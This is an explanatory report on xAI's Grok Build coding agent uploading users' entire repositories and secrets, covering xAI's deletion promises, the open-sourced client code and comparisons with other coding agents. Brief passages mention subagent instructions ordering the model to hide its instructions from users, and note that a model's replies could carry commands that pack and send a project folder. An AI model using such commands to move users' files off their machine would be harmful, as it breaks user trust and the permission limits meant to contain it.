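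In about three hours, xAI went from telling users how to request deletion to promising it for everyone. That was a much better remedy because it covered people who had never heard of the uploads. But calling the deletion precautionary suggested that nothing had gone wrong yet. TNW wrote that Musk had confirmed the uploads, but in the posts that news reports quote, he acknowledged only that xAI had received user data, not whole repositories.

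### The argument over debugging

Some people who objected to the uploads still supported Musk's case for keeping some data. Wes Eklund, the Amazon engineer, called himself a "huge fan" of Musk's work and said he understood the need for some trace data, but he objected to xAI collecting entire repositories with sensitive information in them.

Gergely rejected the argument, writing that a project's history and .env files were of no use for debugging. That goes too far, since an engineer might need the history to reproduce a mistake the agent made with Git, but this would still be a poor reason to copy every user's history without asking. Gergely also thought Musk's post made things worse, because "some amount of data" was a misleading description of what the tool had taken.

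Yet the same newsletter ends by guessing that a few engineers probably caused the whole affair because they wanted to make debugging easier. If so, Musk's post pointed to the real motive, though he did not claim this. He was asking users to share data in future, not explaining why the client had been uploading their repositories.

Some readers were unconcerned. One commenter on Slashdot argued that code ends up with the companies that host AI models anyway. Another replied that people know a remote service receives what they submit, but that this doesn't justify copying everything else on their computer. The second argument is stronger, because no coding task required the upload.

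### The July 15 statement

xAI published a longer statement alongside the source code, presenting it as a response to "user questions about privacy." The company made several claims about the past, and they vary in how well they hold up.

xAI said that Grok Build had fully respected zero data retention (ZDR) since launch. Neither cereblab nor wetlink tested this. Slashdot quotes The Register as saying that ZDR applied to enterprise customers by default, but xAI's statement doesn't include that. According to xAI's June guide, a team had to turn ZDR on. A business that paid for Grok Build but never turned ZDR on may therefore have had its code retained like any consumer's.

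xAI also said that users had "always had the ability to disable data upload" in the program. The local settings that wetlink tested might make this literally true, but nobody has published evidence that they worked in the versions from May.

xAI's statement is inconsistent about whether the data had already been deleted. In one sentence xAI wrote "with all retained data deleted," and in a later one "we are deleting all coding data that was previously retained." The second is more likely to be accurate, and the first probably describes the result users could expect. Anyone who saw only the first would have thought the deletion was finished. An Axios headline had given the same impression a day earlier with the words "wipes customer data," although the article itself said the company would do so in the future.

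xAI's promise was also narrower than Musk's. He had referred to all user data uploaded to SpaceXAI, which taken literally would include every photo and document anyone had given the Grok chatbot. xAI limited its promise to "coding data," which it did not define. That is a sensible reading of what Musk meant, but it may not cover the photos and password database from one user's home directory, which are not coding data in any ordinary sense. If those files went into the same bucket as the repositories, xAI probably deleted them together, but the wording doesn't guarantee it.

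xAI finished by claiming that Grok Build now "goes beyond other major coding products" in protecting privacy. Gergely's answer was that the main competitors had never violated users' trust in this way.

### What xAI did not explain

Neither xAI nor Musk explained in these posts why the client uploaded whole repositories. Willison wrote on July 15 that he had not seen an official explanation. According to CyberInsider, xAI had also not published an account of what it collected or said whether it would notify affected users and organizations.

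Several of the missing facts would change what users should do. One is how long xAI kept each archive, which it presumably knows. If it automatically deleted archives after a week, a developer who tried the tool once in May had little left on its servers by July, but if it deleted nothing, the bucket could have held two months of snapshots.

xAI could also have disclosed how many employees and contractors had permission to open the files, without revealing anything about a particular user. That would have helped businesses judge whether their code had been available to a few engineers or to much of xAI.

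xAI didn't address training in the July 15 statement either. The closest it has come is the consent screen for data retention, which it added to its documentation on July 28, according to Tech Dev Notes. The screen repeats Musk's request of July 13, but asks for data to improve the model and not just for debugging. This shows that xAI considers coding data useful for its models. It doesn't show that xAI trained a model on the repositories it had collected before then.

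### The Register and The Verge

Many people learned about the uploads from the technology news sites The Register, which published at least two articles, or The Verge. *SpaceXAI’s Grok programming tool was uploading its users’ entire codebase* is a repost of the opening of The Verge's article. It credits The Register with the story and cereblab with the findings, and it describes no testing by The Verge, so the article is best called a news report rather than an investigation.

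The Register's second article, which Slashdot quotes at length, covers the company's statement, the source release and Willison's reading of the code. CBINEWS seems to have based its report on The Register's first article. None of the quoted passages describes The Register's staff capturing Grok Build's traffic themselves. The reports on all four sites therefore present the same researcher's evidence.

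CyberInsider wrongly reported that the company did not publicly address the controversy until the July 15 statement. xAI and Musk had both posted about it two days earlier.

### What complete deletion would cover

xAI could delete everything in the grok-code-session-traces bucket with a few commands, without having to work out which files belonged to whom. Deleting one user's data, as /privacy was supposed to do, could be harder, because the server seems to have avoided storing duplicates. If two customers had the same file and xAI kept only one copy, it could not simply erase that copy when one of them asked.

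Deleted files can also remain recoverable. Google Cloud by default lets customers restore files for seven days after deleting them, and a company's own backups may last longer. This is a good reason to say "we are deleting" instead of "we have deleted." A company can still give a date by which its last backup will expire, but xAI's statement didn't include one.

Copies outside the bucket are a bigger problem. Suppose an xAI engineer had investigated a crash during the online shop's tax repair. They might have downloaded the shop's repository to a laptop, attached tax.py to an internal bug report and pasted the error into a chat with a colleague. Emptying the bucket would not remove any of these. To find them, xAI would need records of who had downloaded what, and would then have to ask those people what they did with it.

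Derived data is what a company makes from the original files, such as search indexes, statistics or training datasets. "Zero anything whatsoever" should cover derived data, but "coding data that was previously retained" might not. If xAI had trained a model on the repositories, deleting the files would not change the model. The only reliable way to remove one project's influence from a trained model is to retrain the model without that project.

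Carrying out Musk's promise literally would also have meant deleting the records of what xAI received, which accounts it came from, and who opened it. Those records are the only way to answer most of the unanswered questions, and without them xAI could no longer tell a company whether its code had been in the bucket. It would have been better to list the affected accounts, notify them, and then delete the files but keep the list. Deleting everything at once could also conflict with the law, since a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence.

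### How anyone could check

Users can't see into xAI's storage, so they have to take the company's word unless someone with access, such as an outside auditor, checks it. An auditor could use the bucket's access records to trace every system and person that had copied files from it, then search those places for samples, ideally cereblab's canaries. Finding a canary in an internal xAI database would prove that a copy had survived, but only if the auditor could rule out GitHub as the source, because cereblab has since published the strings.

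xAI already works with auditors. SpaceXSI describes the company as compliant with SOC 2 Type 2, a standard under which outside accountants examine a company's security controls over a period of months. Such a report wouldn't normally confirm that a company had carried out one particular deletion, but xAI could commission a separate check. Musk has shown interest in the idea elsewhere. On July 15 he promised to publish the code of X, his social network, and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the published code was what X was actually running. The posts quoted in the coverage contain no similar offer for the deletion.

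xAI also invited researchers to look for security flaws in Grok Build and report them for rewards of $100 to $20,000. This allows them to study the client but doesn't give them permission to inspect xAI's storage.

A notice to each affected user would be weaker evidence than an audit but more useful in practice. It could list the repositories xAI received and when it received and deleted them. The shop's developer could then decide which keys to replace, and an employer could find out that an employee had used the tool. A company also takes a legal risk if it sends thousands of customers specific written claims that turn out to be false.

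Users covered by European law can ask xAI what personal data it holds about them, and the company generally has to answer within a month. If xAI said it held none, users would still be relying on the company's own account, but a regulator could punish it for a false answer.

Grok Build may offer a crude way to test whether the data was deleted. A user who had kept the hashes of uploaded files could in principle repeat the client's check for duplicates. If the server replied that it still had one of the files, this would be strong evidence against complete deletion. A negative reply would be much weaker evidence that the data was gone, since xAI could have cleared the list used for this check while copies remained elsewhere. Nobody appears to have published the results of such a test.

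### No confirmation by December 2026

As of early December 2026, xAI does not appear to have announced that the deletion is complete. TNW noted in July that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion, and none has become public since. xAI's security FAQ, last updated on October 10, covers data retention in Grok Build but does not mention the July deletion.

xAI quite likely did empty the bucket. It had publicly promised to do so, keeping the files would have risked further scandal, and any employee who knew the company had lied could have told a reporter. It is less certain that xAI deleted every backup, engineer's copy and piece of derived data, since it could have missed some unintentionally.

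Many developers were skeptical of xAI's promise. One Slashdot commenter compared it to "the cheque is in the mail," and another expected the company to keep taking data more quietly. Gergely credited xAI with "some impressive execution" in its last day of repairs but attributed it to fear of losing business customers. The newsletter estimated that rebuilding trust would take years without another security incident, and predicted that xAI would have to offer generous usage limits to win developers back. According to Basenor, xAI had reset all users' limits on the day it released the source code.

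News coverage up to early December mentions no lawsuit or official inquiry over the repository uploads, though a regulator can investigate for months without announcing it. xAI faces legal action over Grok on other grounds. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX on November 23, alleging that executives had let the chatbot's users create sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes a proposed class action in Illinois over the facial data of people who upload photos for Grok to edit.

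A suit over source code might be less attractive than the Illinois case, partly because Illinois law lets people claim fixed sums for the misuse of their facial data without proving that they lost money. A developer whose repository went to xAI would probably have to rely on more general laws, might struggle to show a loss unless someone had misused a key, and would face the $100 limit on liability in xAI's terms. A company with valuable code would have more at stake, but it may not know that an employee used the tool.

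The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the uploads in its public database of AI incidents. The entry, *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets*, classifies them as an incident that harmed people's rights and property. An AI system wrote the entry, and the OECD warns against presenting it as the organization's view. The entry attributes the uploads partly to a malfunction, but the client was running code that xAI had written to collect repositories.

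A regulator could go further than any of the voluntary checks, because it can demand internal records and order a company to delete what it made from the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the maker of Ever, a photo storage app, to delete photos it had kept after users closed their accounts, along with the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

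## What the published source code shows

On July 15 xAI published the source code of Grok Build. Until then, outsiders knew the client only from its network traffic, its logs and fragments of readable text in the compiled program.

### Altman's post and Musk's promise

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had needled xAI on X about the uploads, calling them "concerning," a word that Gergely notes Musk often uses about things he disapproves of. OpenAI stood to gain from a comparison with xAI because the client of its own coding agent, Codex, was already open source. Musk replied a few hours later, promising to open-source Grok Build, and xAI did so the next day.

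Musk had said the release would follow an audit of the code for security vulnerabilities, according to Huxiu's *马斯克连夜开源Grok Build，但84万行代码里还留着上传用户整个代码库的痕迹* (2026), an article from the trade publication InfoQ. xAI's announcement doesn't mention an audit, and the company doesn't appear to have published any results. Automated tools can scan a program of this size in a day, but people can't read it in that time.

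Gergely thought Altman's remark had influenced the release. It may have, though the anger of xAI's own users would have been reason enough. One commenter in skp1995's *Grok Build is open source*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, called the release "the tactical thing" for a company with few users and a bad reputation. SpaceXAI did not mention the uploads in its announcement. It wrote that publishing the code was the most direct way to build "a robust and reliable harness," meaning the software around the model.

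### The client without the servers

xAI published the client: the agent loop, the tools for reading and editing files, the terminal display and the system for plugins. It did not publish the Grok 4.5 model or the software on its servers. The code that chooses the flags for each account, receives files at /v1/storage and puts them in a bucket remains private. The Decoder's *xAI open-sources "Grok-Build" on GitHub after massive data breach* reports that xAI wanted to provide "full transparency," but readers got only one end of the connection.

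The code has an Apache 2.0 license. Anyone may use, change and sell it, even inside a closed commercial product, as long as they pass on the license and copyright notices and mark the files they changed. xAI can't take these rights back from people who follow the terms, although it could stop publishing new versions. The license doesn't cover the Grok name or give anyone access to xAI's model. A developer who builds the client from this code and signs in to xAI still has to accept the company's terms of service.

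Willison counted 844,530 lines of Rust code in Grok Build, excluding blank lines and comments. Codex has 950,933 by the same count. He estimated that about 3 percent of Grok Build's code was vendored, meaning copied into the repository from other projects. The finished program contains more outside code than that, because Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, normally downloads the libraries a program needs when building it. Anyone auditing the client for hidden uploads would have to check those libraries too.

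The release also includes the standing instructions that the client sends to the model. Those for subagents include an order not to reveal them to the user, although the release has now made them public. Willison found that xAI had adapted several file tools from Codex and OpenCode, another open-source agent, apparently in keeping with their licenses.

xAI published all this as a single commit. Outsiders therefore can't see when its programmers added the repository upload, who approved it or what reason they gave at the time. The company had collected its users' Git histories and then released its own code without one.

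### The disabled upload function

The commit that Willison examined starts with b189869, according to his links in skp1995's discussion. Besides gcs.rs, the file for Google Cloud uploads, it contained upload/trace.rs, with a function called upload_session_state(). That function now does the equivalent of this:

```
upload_session_state():
    return error "session_state_upload_unavailable"
```

The server can't change this result, whatever flags it sends. xAI would have to release a new version of the program to restore the function.

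Both file names also appear in version 0.2.93, which cereblab tested. Huxiu reports that the published source has an upload queue and a circuit breaker too, as that version apparently did. So xAI seems to have left much of the upload code in place and disabled it at one or more points.

The function's fixed error doesn't by itself prove that repository uploads are disabled, because the "session state" in its name was the archive of files the agent had read, not the repository bundle. Willison wrote only that the remnants "seem to have been disabled." To be sure, a reader would have to find every part of the client that can reach the code in gcs.rs and check whether any of them still works.

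The Stochastic Parrot searched a later copy, commit 2bdd1d6, for its October 4 editorial. It found no match for "disable_codebase_upload," the flag that had held back repository uploads in July, and none for "git bundle." The session upload still returned the fixed error. The site is automated, but anyone with a copy of the repository can repeat the search:

```
git checkout 2bdd1d6
git grep "disable_codebase_upload"
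git grep "git bundle"
git grep "session_state_upload_unavailable"
```

If the site's results are right, only the last command finds anything. The flag for disabling repository uploads is probably missing because this copy no longer contains the upload feature, not because xAI removed the option to turn it off.

A text search can miss code, however, because programmers often pass the parts of a command separately, as "git" and then "bundle," and a search for the whole phrase would not find them. xAI could also have renamed the flag. The result is good evidence that the July upload code is not there in its old form, but weaker evidence that nothing has replaced it. It does not cover later versions.

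### Why the program and the source differ

The published source code seems to conflict with what people found in the compiled program. Wes Eklund had traced the end of the uploads to a server-side flag, and The Hacker News cited an analysis that found the upload code still present in version 0.2.99.

| What people examined | State of the upload code | What stopped an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Program 0.2.93 | Working | The server's flags, after the shutoff |
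| Program 0.2.99 | Still present | The server's flag |
| Source, commit b189869 (July 15) | Partly present | A fixed error in the session upload |
| Source, commit 2bdd1d6 (by October 4) | No match for the old flag or "git bundle" | A fixed error in the session upload |

One explanation is that xAI changed the program in the days between version 0.2.99 and the release. Another is that the two findings concern different functions, one for whole repositories and one for session archives. A third is that xAI disabled the upload only in the public copy. "Unavailable" would be a natural message for a placeholder used in place of a component xAI chose not to publish.

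The third explanation matters most because it would mean that the official download can do things the source doesn't show. There is some evidence for it. Tech Dev Notes' summary of the official program from September 4 describes "trace uploads" at the end of a turn, yet a month later the session upload in the public source still returned an error. But traces may have had their own upload function by then, so this evidence is inconclusive.

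On the first day, readers also couldn't tell from the version number which official program the source belonged to. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build Src 8adf9013a092* (2026) shows that the public source was first labeled 0.1.220-alpha.4, a lower version than the one cereblab had tested. The label may have been out of date. xAI changed it to 0.2.101 on July 16.

Verdent, a software vendor, quotes a commenter who searched the official program and found the message "Codebase upload skipped: disabled by config (harness.disable_codebase_upload=true)." Searching for that message in the official version 0.2.101 and in the published source with the same version number would be an easy partial check of whether the two match. If only the official program contained it, they would differ. No one seems to have published this comparison.

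In version 0.2.99, only a flag blocked uploads, so xAI could turn them back on without updating the client. The published code has a function that always returns an error, and changing that requires a client update. Huxiu's article mentions the error but mistakenly warns that xAI could still, in theory, turn uploads back on without an update.

### 190 errors and 28 failed tests

Elliot Arledge, whom Gergely describes as a kernel engineer, downloaded the source and tried to run its tests, but they didn't compile. Cargo reported more than 190 errors, all with the same cause.

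A large Rust program consists of packages called crates. Programmers can mark helper code as test-only, and the compiler then leaves it out of ordinary builds. Tests in xAI's crates used such helpers from other crates. When Cargo tests one crate, it builds the others normally, so those helpers are missing. The arrangement can work with another build tool, Bazel. Arledge found an unused Bazel option in about 20 of the crates, which suggests that xAI uses Bazel internally and that the tests had worked with it.

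After Arledge made the helpers available, 24,663 tests passed and 28 failed. Arledge attributed all 28 failures to existing bugs that the broken build had hidden, such as a tool missing from the program's list of tools. This is a good result for a program this large, and it counts against the idea that xAI had published code that was useless.

Arledge asked whether anyone had tried downloading and running the repository before xAI published it. Probably no one had run the tests. But the errors didn't stop people from building the program, because an ordinary build leaves out the tests. Within hours of the release, a commenter in skp1995's discussion listed a modified version that its maker had built from the source.

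Some of the failing tests had read the developer's real ~/.claude/settings.json, a Claude Code settings file. This makes it more likely that the client, not the model, opened the Claude Code file found in the Chinese blogger's upload.

The passing tests don't show that the client protects anyone's privacy, because a test of the old upload function would also have passed if the upload worked.

### Open license, closed project

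xAI does not accept changes from outsiders. The company develops Grok Build in a monorepo, a single internal repository that holds the code of many projects, and copies it to GitHub from time to time. xAI states this in the repository's README, along with the sentence "External contributions are not accepted."

The software developer Schmalbach, in *Grok Build Is Open Source, but xAI Won’t Take Your Patches*, argues that the license is still real even though xAI doesn't accept outside patches. A license covers what people may do with their own copy, while the project's owner decides what goes into the original. Arledge may publish a repaired version of Grok Build, for instance, but people who use xAI's download will benefit only if the company makes the same repairs.

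That fits poorly with how xAI presented the release. In a post that Huxiu translated into Chinese, the company said open-sourcing the tool would let anyone help build a reliable framework. Its contribution guide, as Schmalbach describes it, gives a more accurate purpose: source transparency and local builds.

By September 10 the repository had 26,662 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, and 5,018 forks, which are copies controlled by other people. SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed no open problem reports or proposed changes for it. That is unusual for a program this size and probably reflects the policy, since the same page listed 30 open reports and 71 proposed changes for the company's X algorithm.

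One early fork, gork-build, removed xAI's telemetry and blocked automatic updates from the company. Its users have to trust its maker instead of xAI, but they can read exactly what the maker changed. Maintaining a fork is harder than making one, because someone has to merge its changes with every new copy of the code that xAI publishes. One commenter on Hacker News expected all the early forks to be abandoned within a year.

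### Matching the source to the download

Most Grok Build users install the compiled program from xAI, so the published source code is useful to them only if xAI built that program from it.

The usual way to check whether a download matches its published source is a reproducible build. The online shop's developer would build the source for a given version with the same tools and settings as xAI, then compare the SHA-256 hash of the result with that of the official download. If the hashes matched, the two programs would be identical, and findings about the source would also apply to the download.

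xAI has done some of the groundwork. The repository specifies which version of the Rust compiler to use, and a tool called DotSlash downloads fixed versions of other programs that the build needs. But the README doesn't explain how to reproduce the official file. Its instructions use Cargo, while xAI apparently uses Bazel, and compilers often leave traces of the computer they ran on in the finished program. The hashes would almost certainly differ even if the source were the same, so a mismatch wouldn't show that xAI had hidden anything.

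The repository contains a file called SOURCE_REV, which identifies the version in xAI's monorepo that each public copy came from. Only someone with access to the monorepo, such as an xAI engineer or an outside auditor, could look up that version.

Developers can avoid the problem by building the client themselves and using only that copy, provided they keep automatic updates from replacing it with xAI's file. According to Tech Dev Notes' summary of the July 16 changes, one of the program's modes skips background updates unless the program is running from the official install folder, which would protect a home-built copy in that mode.

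### What the server can still decide

If xAI had published the source in June, a careful reader could have found the repository upload and the condition that controlled it, trace_upload_enabled. But they would still have needed a network capture like cereblab's, or the client's log, to know whether the server was sending "true" or "false" to a given account.

The source does let readers check whether the code for packing up a repository is gone, in which case no flag can restart it.

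Even this has an exception in a coding agent, because the server also delivers the model's replies, which can include commands for the client to run. In principle, a command could pack the shop's folder and send it somewhere even if the client had no upload function. The user's permission rules and sandbox protect against that, and people can check how well the client enforces them by reading the published source.

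The client's source code can't show what xAI does with data after receiving it, because the code would be the same whether xAI's server kept the data or erased it. Appwrite, which sells services to app developers, similarly says in *Grok Build is now open source* that an audit of the client can't prove that xAI erased the data it had already collected.

Developers can use a model running on their own hardware by entering its address in Grok Build's settings file. The agent's ordinary cycle then bypasses xAI's server, and the files it reads stay on the machine unless something else sends them. Appwrite warns that developers still need to check plugins, telemetry and any tool that can use the network.

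## What other coding agents send, and why a company might collect repositories

Commenters under cereblab's analysis asked whether other coding agents also uploaded whole projects. cereblab compared Grok Build with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The Hacker News reported that Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini CLI sent none in an idle test, but it hit a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

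An idle test, presumably with a prompt like "reply OK," gives the model nothing to do, so any large upload must come from the client's background code. That was enough to detect Grok Build's upload. But another client might copy the project only after the agent had edited a file, and only a realistic task would reveal that. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about Gemini CLI than about Claude Code and Codex.

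It also isn't clear how cereblab signed in to Gemini CLI. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, Gemini CLI stopped accepting consumer logins on June 18, 2026, and Google directed those users to a successor, Antigravity. A test in July would have needed a business subscription or an API key, and Google applies different privacy terms to each.

The Hacker News gives no version numbers, run counts or byte totals for the three competitors. Byte totals would be especially useful because they can rule out an upload in any format, while a search for Git bundles alone would miss a project packed as an ordinary archive. For example, an agent that sends 200 kilobytes while working in a repository with 12 gigabytes of random data can't have uploaded the repository.

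### Other tests of the same agents

The Stochastic Parrot, the automated news site, reported three runs each of Claude Code 2.1.270, Codex 0.147.0 and Gemini CLI 0.55.1 in October. It reported no bundles and no sign of the canaries it had planted in four places. The runs deserve little weight until a person repeats the test, because the site used one prompt on one machine and lists an Anthropic model as the judge of a comparison that includes Anthropic's own product.

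Pye made a more detailed comparison in *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, recording the traffic of seven coding agents between July and September 2025. Each agent worked on a small Flappy Bird game, with tasks that included adding a leaderboard, committing the change and reading a file of cloud credentials outside the project. The publisher sells firewalls, so it benefits if outgoing traffic looks worrying, but the results were mostly reassuring.

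Codex contacted only the model's address and any sites that particular tasks required. Gemini CLI included the project's file structure with every request but sent a file's contents only after the agent had read the file. Claude Code's requests were the largest, mostly 200 to 300 kilobytes, and each repeated the whole conversation so far. Cursor, an AI code editor, uploaded full files for context and background processes, whether or not the user had turned on its Privacy Mode.

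Those results are more than a year old, and the programs have changed. Codex sent almost no usage data in Pye's test, but The Stochastic Parrot recorded it sending about 400 kilobytes of metrics to a separate address. The site found only metric names in them, no file contents. The Codex client is open source, so readers can check what it collects.

When Pye blocked the address that receives Gemini CLI's usage data, the program tried to send about 150 times as much of it, apparently because it kept retrying. A tester who looked only at the total amount of data could have mistaken those retries for a file upload.

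### What the makers keep and train on

The traffic shows what leaves the machine, but outsiders depend on the makers' documents for what happens next. Anthropic's *Data usage* covers Claude Code, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers Codex, and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* covers Cursor. Google spreads its rules over several documents, and Google's *Gemini CLI* mainly lists which ones apply to which login. For individual users, the 2026 versions describe these practices:

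| Agent | How long the maker keeps data | Whether it trains on them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | If the user's training setting is on |
| Codex | OpenAI's article gives no period | It may, unless the user opts out |
| Gemini CLI | Depends on the login | Depends on the login |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | Keeps data derived from indexed code, and temporary encrypted copies of files | No |
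| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | May store code and prompts, with no period given | It may |

Anthropic's page doesn't specify the default for the training setting, but Pye described the company's 2025 policy change as a move to an opt-out system. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on business customers' data by default.

A November 2025 version of the documentation for Google's Gemini CLI describes a single "Usage Statistics" setting that controls all optional data collection. Pye found the setting on by default with a free API key, and noted that Google's documentation linked it to training on code. Google promised not to collect or train on the code of customers who used a key for Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses.

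OpenAI has a separate Codex setting for training on "full environments." Changing the ordinary training setting in ChatGPT does not affect it, so OpenAI evidently distinguishes between training on a conversation and training on the environment in which the agent worked. The article doesn't define "full environments" or give the setting's default.

Claude Code can send Anthropic material similar to the session archive that Grok Build collected in July without asking users. After asking a user to rate a session, Claude Code may ask whether Anthropic can look at the transcript. If the user selects "Yes," the client uploads the conversation and the raw session log. It first removes text that matches known formats for keys, but it leaves source code in. Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and promises not to train on it.

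### How Cursor indexes a project

Cursor is the most useful comparison because, like Grok Build in July, it uploads files that no one has asked the agent to open. Gergely, who describes Cursor as a SpaceX acquisition, wondered why Grok Build hadn't used its sister product's method.

Cursor builds an index so that a developer can ask "Where do we calculate sales tax?" and get the right code even if it never uses those words. Cursor's *安全*, a Chinese version of the company's security page, describes the process. For the online shop, it would work like this:

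1. The client computes a hash of every file in the folder, leaving out those listed in .gitignore or a similar file called .cursorignore.
2. It combines the hashes into a Merkle tree, in which each folder has a hash computed from the hashes of everything inside it, and sends the tree to Cursor's server.
3. The client uploads the files that the server needs to index.
4. The server splits each file into chunks and turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
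5. The server stores the embeddings, with an encrypted file path and the line numbers of each chunk.

Cursor checks for changes every 10 minutes, and the tree lets it do so without comparing every file. Suppose the developer changes tax.py in the checkout folder. The hashes of that file, the checkout folder and the whole project change, but the payroll folder's hash doesn't, so Cursor can skip the files in the payroll folder.

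When the developer asks the question, the server turns it into an embedding too and looks for the closest ones in the index. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation:

```
Question about sales tax:   (0.9, 0.2)
Chunk of tax.py:            (0.8, 0.3)
Chunk of mail.py:           (0.1, 0.9)

Distance to tax.py:   √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14
Distance to mail.py:  √(0.8² + 0.7²) = 1.06
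```

The tax.py chunk is closer, so the server sends its encrypted path and line numbers to the client. The client reads those lines from the developer's disk and sends them back for the model to use in its answer. The server therefore doesn't need to keep a readable copy of tax.py between questions.

According to Cursor's own documents, its server creates the embeddings used for indexing, so it has to receive the source code first. This contradicts Gergely's claim that Cursor creates the embeddings on the user's machine and that indexing doesn't require sending source code. Cursor promises that the readable text used to create them "ceases to exist after the life of the request."

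With Privacy Mode on, the differences from Grok Build's bundle mostly concern history and what the company stores:

| In the shop's folder | Cursor's index | Grok Build's bundle in July |
|---|---|---|
| Source files the agent never opens | The server receives the text and keeps embeddings | The server received the text, and xAI kept it by default |
| An ignored .env file | Left out | Left out |
| A key committed on Monday and deleted on Tuesday | Left out if indexing starts later | Included |
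| Commit messages | Left out | Included |

The only parts of Git's history that Cursor indexes are the commits' identifiers, the links between commits and encrypted file names. But if the developer had Cursor open on Monday while the key was in mail.py, the regular update could have uploaded the key with the rest of the file.

The stored index also poses a risk. Cursor acknowledges that researchers have turned embeddings back into text in some cases, and that an attacker who got into its database could learn something about the indexed code. The encrypted paths also reveal part of the folder structure.

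### Possible reasons for taking whole repositories

xAI has not explained why Grok Build uploaded entire codebases, so the purpose can only be inferred from names in the program, what kind of data it collected and when it collected the data.

| Possible purpose | What xAI would need | Would unread files help? | Would history help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging the agent | The conversation, tool calls, errors and changed files | Sometimes | Rarely |
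| Restoring a session or continuing it in the cloud | The conversation and the project's current files | Yes | Some of it |
| Searching the project | The text of the current files | Yes | Not for ordinary searches |
| Training a model | Tasks, the projects they started from, the agent's steps and the results | Yes | Yes |

**Debugging** fits the names best, because the bucket's name contained "session-traces" and programmers commonly use traces to debug. Musk also gave debugging as a reason to retain data. Even files the agent never opened could help. If the tax repair made a test fail because of one of those files, an xAI engineer might need it to reproduce the failure.

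But debugging is a weak explanation for copying everyone's repository, though it explains the session archive well. Most investigations would need far less than a whole repository. A list of changed lines would show what the agent had done, and xAI could have asked for more when a user reported a problem.

**Continuing a session elsewhere** would need the whole project, because an agent on another computer couldn't run the shop's tests with only cart.py and tax.py. When a developer uses Claude Code on the web, for example, Anthropic clones the repository to an isolated virtual machine. A Git bundle would suit this purpose, although the other computer might need only the latest commit, not years of old ones.

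cereblab's captures contain two hints of such a feature. The settings from xAI's server included "session_registry_enabled": true, and during the 12-gigabyte test the client tried to update a session's "replicas," a common term for synchronized copies. The server answered 404, meaning "not found," so the feature may have been unfinished. It also wouldn't explain why the client queued copies both before and after each turn, since continuing a session requires only the latest state. And Anthropic accesses a repository in this way only after the user starts a cloud session with it.

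**Search** is the least likely of the four. An index does need files the agent hasn't opened, since its purpose is to find them. But it has little use for deleted code, and an indexer would normally skip gigabytes of random data. Cursor shows that a company can provide search without permanently storing readable source files. None of the names cereblab published from the Grok Build program suggests embeddings or an index.

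**Training** would make the fullest use of the data. To train a coding model, a company can have it attempt the same task many times in a copy of the project and reward the attempts that pass the tests. The copy has to run, so it needs the complete project, including files the original agent never read. Commits are also useful because each pairs a change with the developer's description of it. Later snapshots could show whether the developer kept the agent's edit or undid it. Even Gergely conceded that the history could help with training.

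The evidence that xAI collected repositories for training is circumstantial. Its terms allowed it to use code for product development, and it later asked users, on a consent screen, for data to improve the model. OpenAI's separate "full environments" setting suggests that a competitor values this kind of data. But the client uploaded cereblab's repository even with "Improve the model" turned off. xAI may have planned to exclude opted-out users' data later, or the upload may have had another purpose.

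The most plausible explanation is that xAI built a general system for collecting data, which it expected to use for debugging and possibly for training. It may not have deliberately chosen to collect the history, since a Git bundle normally includes it. But the "git archive" command packs a single version without the history, so a programmer who had thought about old passwords in the history could easily have left it out.

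### Is collecting this much normal?

Default retention is common in the industry. Anthropic keeps individual users' Claude Code data for at least 30 days. Since June 9, 2026, it has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, as part of its safety work. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives six years as the default retention period for the local session transcripts that its compliance service captures for some organizations. If xAI has ended default retention for Grok Build, its policy is stricter than Anthropic's in this respect.

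A retention policy, however, covers only data the company already has. After the tax repair, a company with a 30-day policy would hold cart.py, tax.py and a few search results. Keeping those files longer would give a thief more time to steal them, but it wouldn't expose the payroll code or the old email key the way uploading the repository did.

cereblab answered the industry defense by listing what was new about Grok Build: it sent secrets unredacted, stored the content in a bucket and didn't mention the upload in its setup materials. The first item is probably not unusual. In Pye's 2025 test, Codex read a file of cloud credentials without asking, and Claude Code usually read it after one confirmation. Pye doesn't report that either agent removed the secrets before sending the contents to the model.

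Users of competing agents also can't easily check what data the companies keep. Data Leverage's *The Coding Agent Data Deal* points out that Claude Code has no web page where users can see which transcripts Anthropic stores, and that the same seems to be true of Codex and Gemini CLI.

Cursor is the hardest case for xAI's critics because it turns on indexing by default and receives almost every text file in the project. The Hacker News wrote that wholesale collection of the workspace was specific to Grok Build, which may be true among the four terminal agents in cereblab's comparison. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may also store "codebase data" and train on it. In 2025, Pye found that Cursor started new accounts with Privacy Mode off and gave users 24 hours to turn it on before training could begin.

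Cursor still differs from Grok Build in important ways. It uses the files for a search feature that benefits the developer, doesn't index the contents of old commits, and lets users turn indexing off in the settings. It also disclosed the practice, and Willison was already discussing Cursor's description of its index in May 2025. If a request arrives without a marker for the user's privacy choice, Cursor's server treats Privacy Mode as on. When a Grok Build user had made no choice, the server's default applied, and in early July that default was to upload.
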